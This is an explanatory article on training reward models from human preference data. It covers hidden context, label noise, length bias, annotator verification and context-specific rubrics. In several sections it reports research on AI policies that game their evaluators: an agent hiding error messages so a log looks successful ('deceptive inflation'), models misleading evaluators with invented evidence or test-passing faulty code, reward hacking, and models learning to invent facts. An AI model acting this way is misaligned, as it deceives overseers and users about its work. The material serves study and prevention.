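Other kinds of data can reveal how strong preferences are. A model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average utility if the ratings measure utility on a common scale. But a scale from 1 to 5 cannot represent one preference as ten times as strong as another. Halpern and colleagues also mention response times and results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough under some conditions.

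### When a majority ranking is acceptable

Random errors often do little harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual error distributions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This condition fails if one response is harder to judge than another, or if a response matters much more to some users than to others, as the grant does.

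Hidden context is also harmless for a pair on which every context agrees. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that the learned reward keeps the true order of such pairs. If one response is better than another in every context, it beats any third response at least as often as the other does, so its Borda count is higher. This guarantee again assumes that scores can vary freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a pair incorrectly even when all annotators agree on it, because the same weights must also fit the other pairs.

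When preferences differ across contexts, a majority ranking is reasonable if the stakes are similar for everyone. If 70% of users like short paragraphs and 30% like bullet points, and neither group cares much, following the majority does little harm. Ranking by average utility also has risks, since a small group with extreme preferences could decide the outcome. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, which may be what a developer wants from a general assistant, though critics say it favours bland ones.

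The case for a majority ranking is weak when the minority has much more to lose, or when annotators differ from the people who will use the model. It is also weak when users will state the deciding fact in their prompts, because a reward model given that fact doesn't have to average over its possible values.

### Two objectives in one dataset

HH-RLHF allows a test on real data because it records whether each comparison came from its helpfulness or harmlessness part. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons and one on both. The third model didn't receive the objective behind each label. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt came with a safe response and a harmful one.

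| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but it scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that merging competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. This is plausible, but the two parts of the dataset also contain different kinds of prompts, so the missing objective may not explain the whole difference. Here the developer could fix the problem by training separate models and combining their scores. That fix isn't available when annotators read the same instruction in different ways, because nobody has a record of the objective.

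### Surface features and undetermined labels

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited labels. With a finite number, a reward model can also learn rules unrelated to anyone's preferences. Suppose the text contains none of the deciding information, so each label is effectively a coin flip. The best prediction for a new pair is then a score difference of zero. But in a small dataset, some features of the text will match the labels by chance, and the model can learn to score responses by those features.

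If 100 unrelated features, such as which response is longer or contains more commas, are checked against 100 such comparisons, each will match the label on about 50 pairs, give or take 5. The feature furthest from 50 will usually match on at least 62 pairs or at most 38, and the model can use either pattern to reduce its training loss. With 100,000 comparisons, a simple feature's match rate would typically differ from 50% by less than 0.2 percentage points. But a large network can still memorise individual examples, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns. It also reports that complex and ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, so the errors are not spread evenly.

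Length can also correlate with the labels for a reason that more data won't remove. An annotator judging two summaries of a contract they can't see may choose the longer one because it looks thorough. Length then partly predicts the labels, and a reward model that learns to favour length is fitting them correctly. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that limited preference data is not enough to distinguish the intended reward from wrong alternatives, and lists keywords, flattery and length among the features that reward models favour regardless of quality.

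In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the winner and loser in up to half of them. Swapping half makes the labels random. To measure how much the models relied on length, he calculated the correlation between length and score across 17,104 held-out responses.

| Labels swapped | Correlation between length and score (Pearson) |
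|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.15 |

At 50%, the Spearman correlation between response length and score, which compares only rankings, was 0.39, so even a model trained on pure noise tended to score longer responses higher. Wu presents 0.39 alongside the 0.16 for clean labels, but they are different measures, so the rise from 0.16 to 0.29 is better evidence that reliance on length grew.

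Length was only a weak cue in the original data. Oprea and Bâra (2026) found in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that preferred responses in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Random swaps weaken every cue in the labels by the same proportion, so they can't have made length more informative relative to quality. A network may learn length easily but need more clean labels to learn subtler signs of quality. Chance is unlikely to explain the result at 50%, because the dataset is so large. The ordering may come from the way the pretrained network represents text, with nothing in the labels to override it.

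These models were also poor at choosing responses. For 200 prompts, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 candidates, and graded the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with 50% swapped labels did no better than random choice, but its own scores for its picks rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

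Accuracy on held-out comparisons falls only slightly when a reward model is moderately damaged. In the smaller of Wu's two networks, swapping 10% of labels reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5, whereas swapping about 16% halved the average score difference. In the larger network, halving that difference took swaps of about 33%. Swaps did much more damage when Wu concentrated them on the pairs with the smallest score differences. Indeterminate comparisons are probably common among these pairs, but Wu reversed every label in that group, whereas missing context would usually make only some of them wrong.

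A dataset with many undetermined labels can still be useful if the rest are correct. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 0.757 and 0.629 on two benchmarks when half of the labels were random. When all of them were random, it scored 0.532 and 0.452, about chance. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley–Terry model fell to chance when half of its labels were flipped. The results are compatible because randomising half of the labels leaves the other half intact, while flipping a random half makes all of them uninformative.

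### Score differences when annotators disagree

Random swaps create artificial disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on real disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained two versions of a Bradley–Terry model based on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One learned from a single aggregated label per pair, and the other learned from every annotator's label as a separate example.

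They then used 500 held-out examples from each dataset to measure the Bradley–Terry probability that the response a model scored higher would win. A probability of 0.5 means that the model scored both responses equally. Agreed pairs are those where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and agreed ties are those where most annotators called the responses equally good.

| Dataset and training labels | Agreed pairs | Agreed ties | Diverging preferences |
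|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, aggregated | 0.786 | 0.66 | 0.798 |
| MultiPref, individual | 0.669 | 0.58 | 0.663 |
| HelpSteer2, aggregated | 0.751 | 0.67 | 0.722 |
| HelpSteer2, individual | 0.718 | 0.63 | 0.678 |

The result for aggregated labels is unsurprising because a three-to-one vote and a unanimous vote produce the same winner. Individual labels preserve the split and, as expected, brought the diverging pairs closer to 0.5, but they also made the models less decisive on agreed pairs. The difference between agreed and diverging pairs was 0.006 on MultiPref and 0.040 on HelpSteer2. If the held-out examples had the same proportion of diverging preferences as the full datasets, there were only about 195 such examples in MultiPref and 120 in HelpSteer2, so a difference of a point or two means little.

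Some preference is justified on diverging pairs, because a vote of three to one would support a probability of 0.75. But the models trained on individual labels also gave probabilities of only 0.669 and 0.718 on agreed pairs, where the votes supported much higher ones. This would be expected if the models could not distinguish the two kinds of pairs from the text and learned an average for both. They were better at recognising ties, perhaps because two responses of similar quality often look alike.

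Zhang and colleagues separated the groups somewhat better with a different method, training a model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated 1-to-5 ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on ties. But the difference rose to 1.34 on pairs where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. With rewards like these, a policy gains almost as much from taking one side of a sharp disagreement as from giving the answer that everyone prefers.

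## Matching the label to what the annotator can check and the model can know

A correct label can reward guessing if the annotator has a fact that the policy lacks, as with the pharmacy's opening hours. The opposite mismatch arises when a response makes a claim the annotator can't check.

### Why correct answers can teach guessing

In an April 2023 lecture at UC Berkeley on truthfulness in language models, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman compared the facts a model absorbs from its original training text to a graph stored in the network, The Decoder reported. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how to use that graph. If an example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that already has this fact learns to report what it has stored. If an example asks for the title of the film about Han Solo and the model has never come across the film, it learns to produce a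 plausible title, even though the answer in the data, "Solo", is correct. Training on wrong answers can do the opposite and teach a model to withhold facts it has.

The best answer to train on therefore depends on what the model knows, which the person writing the example usually can't see. OpenAI listed this problem among ChatGPT's limitations when it launched in 2022.

Schulman's examples were demonstrations, which a model learns to copy, and he saw reinforcement learning as part of the solution. Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that under reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and invented answers are usually wrong, so guessing should earn low scores in the long run. This works only if the scorer can recognise a wrong answer. A program with a reference answer can do this, but a reward model trained on comparisons often can't. Schulman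 acknowledged that OpenAI's labellers sometimes lacked the information to verify a statement, and that its reward model did not effectively signal how much more correct one answer was than another. Reinforcement learning from preference data can therefore still encourage guessing.

One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, models trained only on demonstrations invented facts less often than models that had also gone through RLHF. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. A second objection was that developers usually update the whole network, so fine-tuning might add the missing fact to the graph. Goldberg allows for this in the post, but notes that memorising one answer doesn't help with the next question, and that a model which generalises from such examples learns to make things up.

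### A worked example with years

Suppose users ask when various small-town bridges opened, and the policy is right 10% of the time when it names a year. Annotators who look up the year prefer a correct year to "I am not sure" in 90% of comparisons, and prefer "I am not sure" to a wrong year equally often. The reward model can't distinguish correct years from wrong ones, so it gives every year the same score and learns only how often annotators prefer a year to "I am not sure".

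What it learns depends on where the years in the comparisons came from.

| Years in the comparisons | How often the year wins | Fitted score difference | Years named per 100 questions after training | Wrong years among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct years supplied by the developer | 90% | +2.2 | 90 | 81 |
| The policy's own guesses, which annotators check | 18% | −1.5 | 18 | 16 |
| The policy's own guesses, which annotators can't check and prefer 70% of the time for being specific | 70% | +0.85 | 70 | 63 |

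The last two columns assume a drift penalty of β = 1 and a policy that originally named a year for half the questions. With β = 0.1, the first policy would name a year almost every time and the second almost never.

When the developer supplies the years, the annotators judge every fact correctly. But the reward model can't distinguish those years from the policy's guesses, so it rewards both, and 90% of the assertions it rewards are false. When the same annotators check the policy's own guesses, an answer that gives a year wins only 18% of comparisons (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), so the reward favours admitting uncertainty.

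Answers from a stronger model cause the same problem as answers that the developer looked up. According to Goldberg, an open model trained to imitate GPT's answers learns to make up facts when it lacks GPT's knowledge, and may learn to abstain on questions that it could have answered. A developer who reuses someone else's preference data for a different policy runs a similar risk.

Using the policy's own guesses is not always enough. Suppose half of the questions are about famous bridges, for which the policy names the right year 95% of the time, and half are about obscure ones. A response that names a year then wins 86% of comparisons about famous bridges and 18% of those about obscure ones. A reward model that can't distinguish the two groups learns the average, 52%, and barely favours either response. In practice, a reward model can probably recognise some obscure subjects, since it usually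 starts from a pretrained language model that already has some knowledge of them.

### How models memorise false statements in rewarded responses

Even a reward for the correct year applies to the whole response, which might also name an architect who never existed. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models learn such false statements. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families with GRPO. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

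The researchers used two question sets, each with 3,609 questions for training and 1,000 held out. For TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, they started from the developers' finished models. QuALITY asks about particular articles and short books, so they first trained the models on those texts and on example answers.

Atmakuru and Goyal used GPT-4.1-mini to extract false statements from the reasoning in responses with a correct final answer. It checked statements against the original text for QuALITY and against web pages for TriviaQA. It then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement and three plausible alternatives as the options. For example, if a model's reasoning had placed Mount Everest in Arizona, the question would ask where the mountain is. The memorisation score is the model's average rate of choosing the false statement at later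 checkpoints, minus its rate at the last checkpoint before the reward. For comparison, they also extracted false statements from answers to the held-out questions, which received no reward.

In a separate test, they replaced one alternative with "None of the above" and measured how often the models chose it. The table averages the results over the six models.

| | QuALITY | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
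| Increase in choosing rewarded false statements (percentage points) | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| Increase in choosing unrewarded false statements (percentage points) | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| "None of the above" chosen before the reward | 27.0% | 32.1% |
| "None of the above" chosen after the reward | 18.8% | 25.8% |

Averaged over both datasets, recall rose by 4.83 points for rewarded statements and 0.17 for unrewarded ones. Recall of rewarded statements rose for every model on both datasets, by 3.19 to 6.88 points. "None of the above" answers fell by 7.23 points on average, partly because of one model's 17.64-point drop on QuALITY. They did not fall consistently on the held-out questions.

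On TriviaQA, the scores for false statements that a model retracted later in its reasoning were almost the same as for those it didn't retract, differing by at most 0.18 points. A second round of training generally didn't erase the memorised statements. Adding a small drift penalty on QuALITY reduced the average score by only 0.52 points.

Memorisation was strongest on the hardest questions, where few responses were correct. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's normalisation may explain this. A correct response receives a value of +2.65 if it is the only correct one of eight, but +0.38 if seven are correct. A false statement in a lone correct response could therefore be reinforced about seven times as strongly.

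The comparison with held-out questions is good evidence that training on a response makes its false statements easier to recall, but weaker evidence that the models will state them. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a statement from a list doesn't mean a model would write it unprompted. They also found that the probability of generating the rewarded statements rose sharply after the update. This measure is closer to ordinary use, but it isn't a count of errors in new answers. Choosing "None of the above" is also different from replying "I don't know" to an open question.

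The experiment's rewards came from reference answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to human comparisons. Annotators who read the whole response might reject one with an obvious falsehood. They can't do this if the developer shows them only the final answer, or if the falsehood is hard to spot. In the experiment, roughly 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false statements.

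### When annotators judge from partial information

Schulman said in his lecture that RLHF relied on human approval, which rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. In their model, the policy has access to everything that happens, while the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges by the average value of the possibilities. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and O(s) what the evaluator observes. RLHF then learns the apparent value

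G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences s′, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the evaluator gives to s′ after observing O(s).

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, a success is worth 6 to the user, and a failure is worth −4. Suppressing errors lowers the value by 1 in either case, because it makes later problems harder to diagnose. A normal installation is then worth 1 on average, and one with suppressed errors is worth 0.

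The evaluator values a log that reports success at 6. An empty log could mean that the agent hid a failure, which is worth −5, or that it never tried, which is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is only 10% likely, an empty log seems worth −0.5. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth (6 − 0.5)/2 = 2.75, and RLHF rewards it over a normal installation. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely, the apparent value falls to 0.75 and RLHF rewards the normal installation instead. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example, and the learned policy changed its behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

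Evaluators can also cause trouble by being too suspicious. For example, an installation may normally print no message when it succeeds. If the evaluator takes this silence as a sign that the agent did nothing, the policy learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if it has a higher apparent value than the best policy and leads the evaluator to overestimate its results more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. In the second problem, overjustification, a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation at the cost of true value. They prove that if a policy is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal, it must show at least one of these problems compared with any truly optimal policy that is not optimal for RLHF.

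The proof is short. Write J for a policy's true average value, J_obs for its apparent average value, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the evaluator's average overestimation and underestimation. For every policy,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The RLHF policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

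The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that the same events always produce the same observation, and that the evaluator doesn't know which policy produced the log. An evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would judge its average value correctly, but annotators rarely do both.

A developer could try to adjust the scores to account for what annotators believed. Lang and colleagues did this in four simulated settings. Their corrected method found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck, while standard RLHF found it in none. But they knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs exactly, and some ambiguity remained even then. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons can't determine the value of each outcome separately.

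### How often people approve wrong answers

Shortly after the paper by Lang and colleagues, Wen and colleagues reported experiments with real people that seemed to confirm the problem. Besides the overall error rates given earlier, they measured how often evaluators approved wrong answers. On passage questions, this rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after RLHF with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. On programs, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

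Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later disputed these findings. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, where a policy gains reward without doing the task better. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the ICLR Blogposts version, they add that they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

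The increases after RLHF are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. The error rates from before RLHF are more useful because they don't depend on the disputed training stage. They were already high enough that a preference dataset could contain many wrong labels even if no policy had learned to exploit its annotators.

### Giving annotators evidence

One solution is to make responses easier to check. OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web, quoted useful passages, and wrote long answers with citations. The questions came from a Reddit forum and ranged from science to current events. Schulman said on the podcast Talk RL that the raters often knew nothing about the topics and would have found it really hard to judge the answers without citations, but that with them the team got good feedback. This is a developer's account rather than a controlled comparison.

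Schulman mentioned that a single comparison might take half an hour, although training used only the final choice. The raters also scored answers for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, but using these scores brought little improvement. Schulman worried less about random errors than about consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Missing evidence can produce consistent bias, as with the summaries of the unseen contract.

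A citation lets an annotator check whether a source supports a claim, but the source may be unreliable, or the response may leave out a passage that contradicts the claim. Annotators should therefore be able to open the source and read the text around the quotation. It's also safer for software to copy quotations from the page than for the policy to write them from memory. The instructions should ask for evidence only where the choice depends on it. Otherwise, the policy may learn to overjustify, for example by attaching several citations to a well-known fact such as the boiling point of water.

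Another option is to have a second model check responses against sources. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, did this for two Qwen3 models. They took factual prompts from real conversations, collected up to ten web pages for each, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During reinforcement learning, a larger model compared each response with relevant extracts from these pages. The response received a reward of 0 if it contradicted them and 1 otherwise.

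They compared this with training on preference pairs. To build each pair, they generated eight responses to a prompt, calculated the share of each response's claims that the web pages supported, and chose the two responses with the largest difference in that share, whose lengths also had to be within 10% of each other. They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from comparisons without a separate reward model.

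| Training | False claims in long answers |
|---|---|
| None | 76.2% |
| DPO on source-checked pairs | 66.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward based on the share of supported claims | 51.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward of 0 for any contradiction | 45.8% |

Training on source-checked pairs reduced false claims, but much less than the rewards did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because new responses were checked throughout reinforcement learning, while the pairs came from a fixed set. The reward of 0 for any contradiction lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for the reward based on the share of supported claims.

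Chen and colleagues' checker tested only for contradictions. If none of the pages gives the year a bridge opened, any year gets full reward, so the mismatch remains for claims the sources don't cover. "I don't know" also gets full reward, and the drift penalty helps keep the policy from abstaining on everything.

### Specialist annotators and a "cannot verify" option

For many technical claims, a source helps only someone who can understand it. A specialist may notice an error that a general annotator would miss, but expertise doesn't guarantee a thorough check. Wen and colleagues recruited ten computer science and electronics students with Python experience. The students could write tests and run the programs, but they still misjudged 31.3% of those the model produced before RLHF. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Before paying for greater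 expertise, a developer could require a few difficult test cases, such as very large inputs.

Specialists will also meet claims that they can't check, so every annotator should be able to choose "cannot verify". Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap judgements based on partial information with expensive ones based on full information. The developer could use "cannot verify" labels to find where the expensive judgements are needed. If no one can provide the missing information, the developer shouldn't use the comparison to teach the reward model anything about that claim, and shouldn't record it as a tie.

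A "cannot verify" option works only if choosing it doesn't cost annotators money. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged evaluators from choosing 50% confidence. When evaluators judged programs, they earned $9 for a correct judgement with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for "unsure". Someone with an even chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, $3 more than by honestly answering "unsure". For labelling, a developer could pay the same for "cannot verify" as for a choice, and audit a sample of the "cannot verify" answers to discourage annotators from using the option to save time.

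But annotators don't always realise that they have failed to verify something. A fluent explanation with an invented quotation may leave them confident in the wrong answer. To measure how often this happens, a developer still needs some comparisons whose correct answers have been established independently.

### Testing whether the policy knows a fact

These measures don't help when annotators can check a fact that the policy doesn't have. Before deciding which response to prefer, the developer can ask the policy the same question several times and compare its answers with the correct one. If the policy is usually right, the correct answer should be preferred to abstention. If it is rarely right, abstention should be preferred unless the developer adds a source to the prompt.

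Several sampled answers are much more informative than one. For example, a developer could treat a fact as known if at least five of ten independent answers are correct.

| How often the policy is right | Treated as known after one sample | Treated as known after ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 90% | More than 99.9% |

Ten samples separate clear knowledge from occasional lucky guesses very well, but facts that the policy gets right half the time remain uncertain. The best threshold also depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

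The developer needs the correct answer for this test, because a policy can repeat the same wrong answer. It might give 1874 as the opening year in all ten samples, although the bridge opened in 1847. Agreement between samples is still some evidence of knowledge when no reference answer is available, but it shouldn't replace looking for one.

There is decent indirect evidence that a policy can learn to abstain selectively. Schulman said that language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to simple questions. After Chen and colleagues trained them, models allowed to reply "I don't know" gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, two sets of factual questions. Accuracy stayed about the same when the models had to give a best guess, so they hadn't simply lost knowledge. Chen and colleagues rewarded the models' own answers during training, though, and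 didn't test using repeated samples to choose the winner in a preference dataset.

GRPO already produces several responses to each question, so a developer who uses it can count the correct ones with little extra work. Questions with only one or two correct responses deserve particular attention because Atmakuru and Goyal found the strongest memorisation on them. Leaving these questions out might reduce memorisation, but it would also remove chances to teach the policy to abstain.

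If the developer decides that annotators should prefer abstention, it needs to tell them why. Otherwise an annotator who looks up the bridge may reasonably prefer the correct year to "I am not sure" and reverse the intended label. The developer also has to repeat the test when the policy changes, because a larger model may know the year, as may the same model after further training.

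## Writing the missing context into the data

A developer can fix many indeterminate comparisons by adding the fact that decides them, such as the purpose of the list in the duplicates request. The developer must then give that fact to every model that needs it and check that the reward model has learned to use it.

### What a developer can add

| Addition | Example for the duplicates request | Cost or risk |
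|---|---|---|
| The user's purpose | "I'm cleaning an event log." | Cheap if the annotator wrote the prompt; otherwise someone has to ask the user or guess |
| A user profile | "Works in operations, reads Python well, likes short answers." | Covers many prompts but settles fewer comparisons, and may contain personal data |
| A system prompt (instructions that an application's developer places before the conversation) | "You help engineers analyse server logs." | Covers a whole application but is often too general |
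| A scenario | "An engineer is tracing what happened before a crash." | The reader has to work out which response it favours |
| A criterion, or a rubric (a list of criteria) | "The function keeps the original order." | Someone has to write it for each prompt, and a bad one fixes the wrong label |
| The attached document | The log file | Takes time to read and computation to process, and may be confidential |

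If nobody recorded the context, a developer can generate it. Malaviya and colleagues gave each follow-up question a set of possible answers. For a five-day trip to Switzerland, one question was about the budget, with the possible answers economy, mid-range and luxury. They kept the questions that three language models all rated important, then had GPT-4o choose one answer to each so that the answers were consistent with one another.

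They also asked 251 people to check the generated context for 154 queries. Most checkers considered about 76% of the questions important, and judged about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. Roughly a quarter of the questions may therefore lengthen the prompt without helping people choose a response.

### Who has to receive the context

The reward model's input must include any context the annotator uses, and so must the policy's input if the policy is supposed to act on that context. If only the annotator has the context, it becomes hidden context and the reward model averages over it.

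A different problem arises when the reward model receives the context but the policy doesn't. Suppose the reward model is told the list's purpose and scores the order-preserving function 2.2 points higher for event logs and the shorter function 2.2 points higher for mailing lists. If the two purposes are equally common and the policy receives only the bare request, both functions get the same average reward. The policy can't learn when to write each one, even though every score is correct.

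An experiment by Malaviya and colleagues shows how much the recipient matters. They compared responses from GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash.

| Who received the context | Model evaluators preferring GPT-4o / Gemini | Human evaluators preferring GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39% / 53% | 40% / 49% |
| Evaluators only | 54% / 46% | 41% / 51% |
| Evaluators and the responding models | 68% / 32% | 53% / 33% |

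The remaining judgements were ties. Human evaluators changed their favourite only when the responding models also had the context, though these samples were again small.

The prompt doesn't need to state a criterion that the policy could work out for itself. A rubric for a medical question might require a warning that two drugs interact, which a competent answer would include anyway. But if the rubric requires language suitable for a nurse, the prompt has to mention the nurse. *PaperGym* (2026) describes a check that could help separate these cases, in which a language model marks each criterion that follows directly from the question. *PaperGym* treats a high share of such criteria as a defect, because the question then reveals how answers will be graded. A builder of preference data could instead take the criteria that don't follow from the question and move any that depend on facts about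 the user into the prompt.

### How much error comes from assuming the wrong context

The bound that Pitis and colleagues place on a reward model's error takes only a few steps to derive. Write Δ(c) for the true margin in the user's actual context c, meaning the utility of response A minus that of response B, and Δ̂(c) for the reward model's estimate of that margin. If the model assumes a different context ĉ, its estimate is Δ̂(ĉ). Adding and subtracting Δ̂(c) gives

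Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ) = [ Δ(c) − Δ̂(c) ] + [ Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ) ]

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

| Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ) | ≤ | Δ(c) − Δ̂(c) | + | Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ) |

The total error is therefore at most the prediction error given the true context plus the difference made by assuming the wrong one.

Suppose the list is an event log and the true margin is 2.0 in favour of the order-preserving function. Given that context, the reward model would estimate 1.8, but it treats the list as a mailing list and estimates −1.5. Of the total error of 3.5, 0.2 is prediction error and 3.3 comes from the wrong context. Even if training improved the event-log estimate to 2.0, the model would still be off by 3.5 whenever it treated the list as a mailing list.

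The two parts add up exactly here, but they can also partly cancel. If the estimates were 2.6 in the right context and 1.9 in the wrong one, the bound would be 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, but the actual error would be only 0.1.

A similar bound covers prompts with several plausible contexts z. If p(z | x) is the true probability of each context given prompt x, and p̂(z | x) the probability that the model in effect assumes, the error is at most

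Σ p(z | x) · | Δ(z) − Δ̂(z) | + Σ | Δ̂(z) | · | p(z | x) − p̂(z | x) |

Suppose 80% of the lists are event logs, but the model behaves as if 50% were. Its margins of 2.2 for logs and −2.2 for mailing lists are exactly right, so the sum on the left is zero. Its share for each type is off by 0.3, so the sum on the right is 2.2 × 0.3 + 2.2 × 0.3 = 1.32. The actual error is also 1.32, because the true average margin is 1.32 and the model's is zero.

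The bound assumes that the ideal score for an ambiguous prompt is average utility, which ordinary preference training doesn't recover. It also doesn't establish how specific the context should be. At one extreme, the context could be "The preferred response is A", which removes all prediction error but requires someone to know the answer already. A broad profile is easier to supply and reuse, but the reward model then has to infer more.

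### Preference-reversal data

To test whether reward models can use context, Pitis and colleagues built the paired examples described earlier, such as the two essays on pineapple pizza. They took 42,000 prompts without an explicitly correct answer and had GPT-4 Turbo write two criteria and two responses for each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a scenario that implied each criterion without stating it, and reviewed the results. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers labelled 100 items with criteria and 100 with scenarios without seeing the intended answers. Their labels matched the intended answers for 97% of the criteria items and 95% of the scenario items.

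A 2024 study tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model before and after fine-tuning it on a mixture of reversal data and ordinary comparisons.

| Test data | Without context | With context | With context, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal data, criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversal data, scenarios | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench, system prompts | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
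| Preference Bench, criteria | 89.4% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

The 98.5% comes from test items made by the same process as the training data. Multifaceted Bench was built by other researchers, so it is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar data, and fine-tuning still added nearly 11 percentage points there. Preference Bench also supplies criteria, but the model picked the right response 89.4% of the time without them. High accuracy on such a dataset is therefore not evidence that a reward model uses the context.

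A single profile can help with many prompts, though less than a specific criterion. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test set as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred a profile from some of each user's preferences, and the fine-tuned model used that profile to predict the rest. Its average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with one inferred from two preferences, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the actual profile. Pitis and colleagues conclude that 16 to 32 preferences recover most of the benefit. Inferring a real person's profile may take more, because the invented users had tastes simple enough to describe in a paragraph, and the same model labelled their preferences and inferred their profiles.

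### Rubrics as context

Context is still necessary even with better general reward models. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models. Their accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on a correctness-oriented benchmark and from 60.0% to 68.7% on subjective everyday comparisons. Since 2024, much of the work on supplying criteria has used rubrics.

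Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric and had a language model judge which criteria a response met. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Two rubrics with the same criteria can favour different responses. The following example applies their weights to the duplicates request: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

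| Criterion | Order-preserving function | Shorter function | Weight for an event log | Weight for a mailing list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original order | Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Handles an empty list | Yes | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fits on one line | No | Yes | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The order-preserving function scores 1.7/2.0 = 0.85 for an event log, and the shorter one scores 0.5. The scores are reversed for a mailing list. A developer can use such scores directly as rewards or turn them into comparisons. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes earlier work that scored responses against checklists to build preference pairs for DPO.

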